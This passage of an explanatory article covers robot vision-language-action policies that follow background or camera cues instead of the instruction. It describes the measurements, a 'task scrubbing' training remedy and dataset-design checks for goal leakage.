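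Susceptibility to these cues varied widely between models. With the largest difference in viewpoint, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA followed the cue in 99% to 100% of crossed LIBERO trials. SmolVLA never did, but it completed the requested task in only 10% of them. Replacing its vision-language backbone with an earlier version raised the shortcut rate to 45%. A version with Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest backbone on general benchmarks, also took the shortcut often. Prior training on robot actions also affected susceptibility. In RoboTwin, SmolVLA again never followed the background, but the same model with an untrained action expert always did.

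#### What blocking attention showed

To locate the shortcut inside the network, the researchers compared its internal activity in a crossed trial with two averages from training, one for the requested task and one for the task that the cue suggests. Their action margin is

(distance to the requested task's average − distance to the cue's average) / distance between the averages.

A positive margin means the activity is closer to what the cue suggests. The margin can be computed from the first frame of an episode alone, without robot trials. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint gap, its rank correlation with the shortcut rate was 0.83.

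Gerigk and colleagues then blocked the action part of the network from receiving one kind of input at one layer at a time. Blocking the image in early layers generally moved the margin away from the cue, so the shortcut enters there. In later layers, the instruction could shift the activity back towards the requested task. This correction was strongest in SmolVLA and weak or reversed in models prone to the shortcut.

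#### Task scrubbing

Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features before they reach the main network. The classifier learns to succeed, while the layers that produce the features learn to make it fail. Training minimises

action loss + w × task classification loss,

with the sign of the second term's gradient reversed for the visual layers. The weight w sets how strongly the two compete.

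The table shows averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing. "Familiar" means the pairings seen in training.

| Test | Model | Requested task, crossed | Shortcut, crossed | Success, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| LIBERO | MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| LIBERO | π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
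| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 98% → 95% |
| RoboTwin | π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |

The π0.5 average on LIBERO combines two runs in which scrubbing worked with a third that still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. On the real robot, when both cup colour and towel were cues, success in crossed trials rose from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for the version with the older backbone. These real-robot results come from one training run each.

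Scrubbing doesn't erase the cue, because a simple classifier could still predict the task from the image features after training. Gerigk and colleagues argue that these features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction a more stable signal to learn from. Directly penalising attention to the image was less effective, leaving π0 with a 68% shortcut rate and π0.5 with 79%, although the researchers' measure of language influence was above 90% in every model.

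The researchers chose w separately for each model and setting based on success in crossed trials, so a designer using the method still has to stage some crossed scenes. The method may also suppress useful features, since an object's position can both identify the task and be necessary for grasping. That could explain some of the losses on familiar pairings. All of the tests involve only two tasks.

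### Recording without a pattern

The easiest precaution is to mix tasks within each recording session. In *DROID*, the operator enters every task that is possible in the current scene, and software picks one at random for each new episode. The software also occasionally prompts the operator to make a random change, such as moving a camera, changing the lighting or adding an object. Because the prompts don't depend on the task, neither the session nor the change should predict the goal.

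Recording tasks in a fixed order can let the scene reveal the task. In one Open X-Embodiment sub-dataset, from a Berkeley laboratory, Xing and colleagues found that people moving about had changed the background at the same times as the task changed. The puzzle recordings in *Beyond Linear Decodability* use a fixed order of pieces within each collection. The paper counts 245 clips in which only one piece is left, so the scene reveals the target. The problem seems to extend to every clip, because each collection uses a different set of three pieces. If no others were on the table, the remaining pieces identify both the collection and the next target.

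Designers should randomize nuisance factors independently of the goal. If they can't vary the camera across all tasks, it is safer to keep it fixed, since the policy can't infer the goal from a constant viewpoint. However, a policy trained this way is fragile when the camera moves. Changing the sampling weights can balance the pairings of task and camera already in the dataset, but it can't add missing ones.

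Discarding failed demonstrations can also link a scene's features to the task. Suppose scripted attempts at one task often fail under a low shelf. If the designer removes only the failures, a low shelf becomes evidence for the other tasks. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *RoboInF*, which presents a simulated benchmark with six to 12 instructions per starting state. If the demonstration for any instruction fails, they discard the whole scene. This left 566 of 1,006 candidate scenes, each with a successful demonstration of every instruction. They also keep all the demonstrations from a scene in the same split, so no test scene appears in training.

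### Guessing the goal from the first frame

A designer can check for remaining leaks by training a classifier to predict the goal before the robot moves:

1. Take the first frame of each episode from every camera, together with the starting joint angles.
2. Train a classifier to predict the instructed task, and test it on other episodes.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of the best guess from task frequencies alone.
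4. If it does better, hide the objects, the background or the joint angles in turn to find the source.

The classifier's loss, the average −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct goal, is an upper bound on H(G|O) for those first observations, apart from sampling error. If four equally common goals give a loss of 0.3 bits on new episodes, at most about 0.3 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal remain. A loss of 2 bits is much less conclusive, because a stronger network might find a cue that this one missed.

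#### How to split the episodes

The choice of test episodes can reverse the result. *Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed a study that identified which of 40 kinds of picture people were looking at from their brain signals. The original experiment showed all 50 pictures of one kind in a row. Accuracy was about 93% when training and test trials came from the same blocks, but fell to chance when they came from different blocks. In new recordings with the pictures shuffled, a classifier couldn't identify the kind of picture but could identify the block far better than chance. A reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), argues that shuffling itself makes the pictures harder to recognise, but this doesn't explain why the classifier could identify the blocks.

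Robot recordings call for testing a task classifier on both held-out episodes from the training sessions and entirely new sessions. Suppose each session contains one task and has its own random lighting. The classifier will do well on the held-out episodes because it can recognise the session, and a policy could fit the training data the same way. Its accuracy will fall to chance on new sessions, so a designer who ran only that test would miss the leak. High accuracy on new sessions suggests a consistent link between the scene and the task, such as a camera that is always used for the drawer task.

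#### What the classifier can miss

Like a goal-blind policy, the classifier can miss cues that work only in combination with the instruction. In one synthetic dataset from *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, two sentences each contain a code word, and only the pair determines the answer. A robot dataset could have the same flaw if the milk is always on the left and the soup on the right when the tablecloth is blue, and they swap places when it is white. If both goals are equally common with each cloth, the first frame doesn't predict the goal, but a policy can still use the word "milk" and the colour of the cloth to reach for the correct side without recognising the milk.

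A first-frame test also doesn't check the text and can't detect cues that appear later, such as an operator who moves more slowly in one task. Kim and colleagues list instruction wording and demonstrator style among the biases that their visual method doesn't address.

A classifier's success, like a goal-blind policy's, shows only that a policy could use the leak. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that language models often used the full input even when part of it was enough to guess the answer. To find out whether a particular policy uses the leak, a tester has to cross the suspected cue with the goal, as Gerigk and colleagues did.
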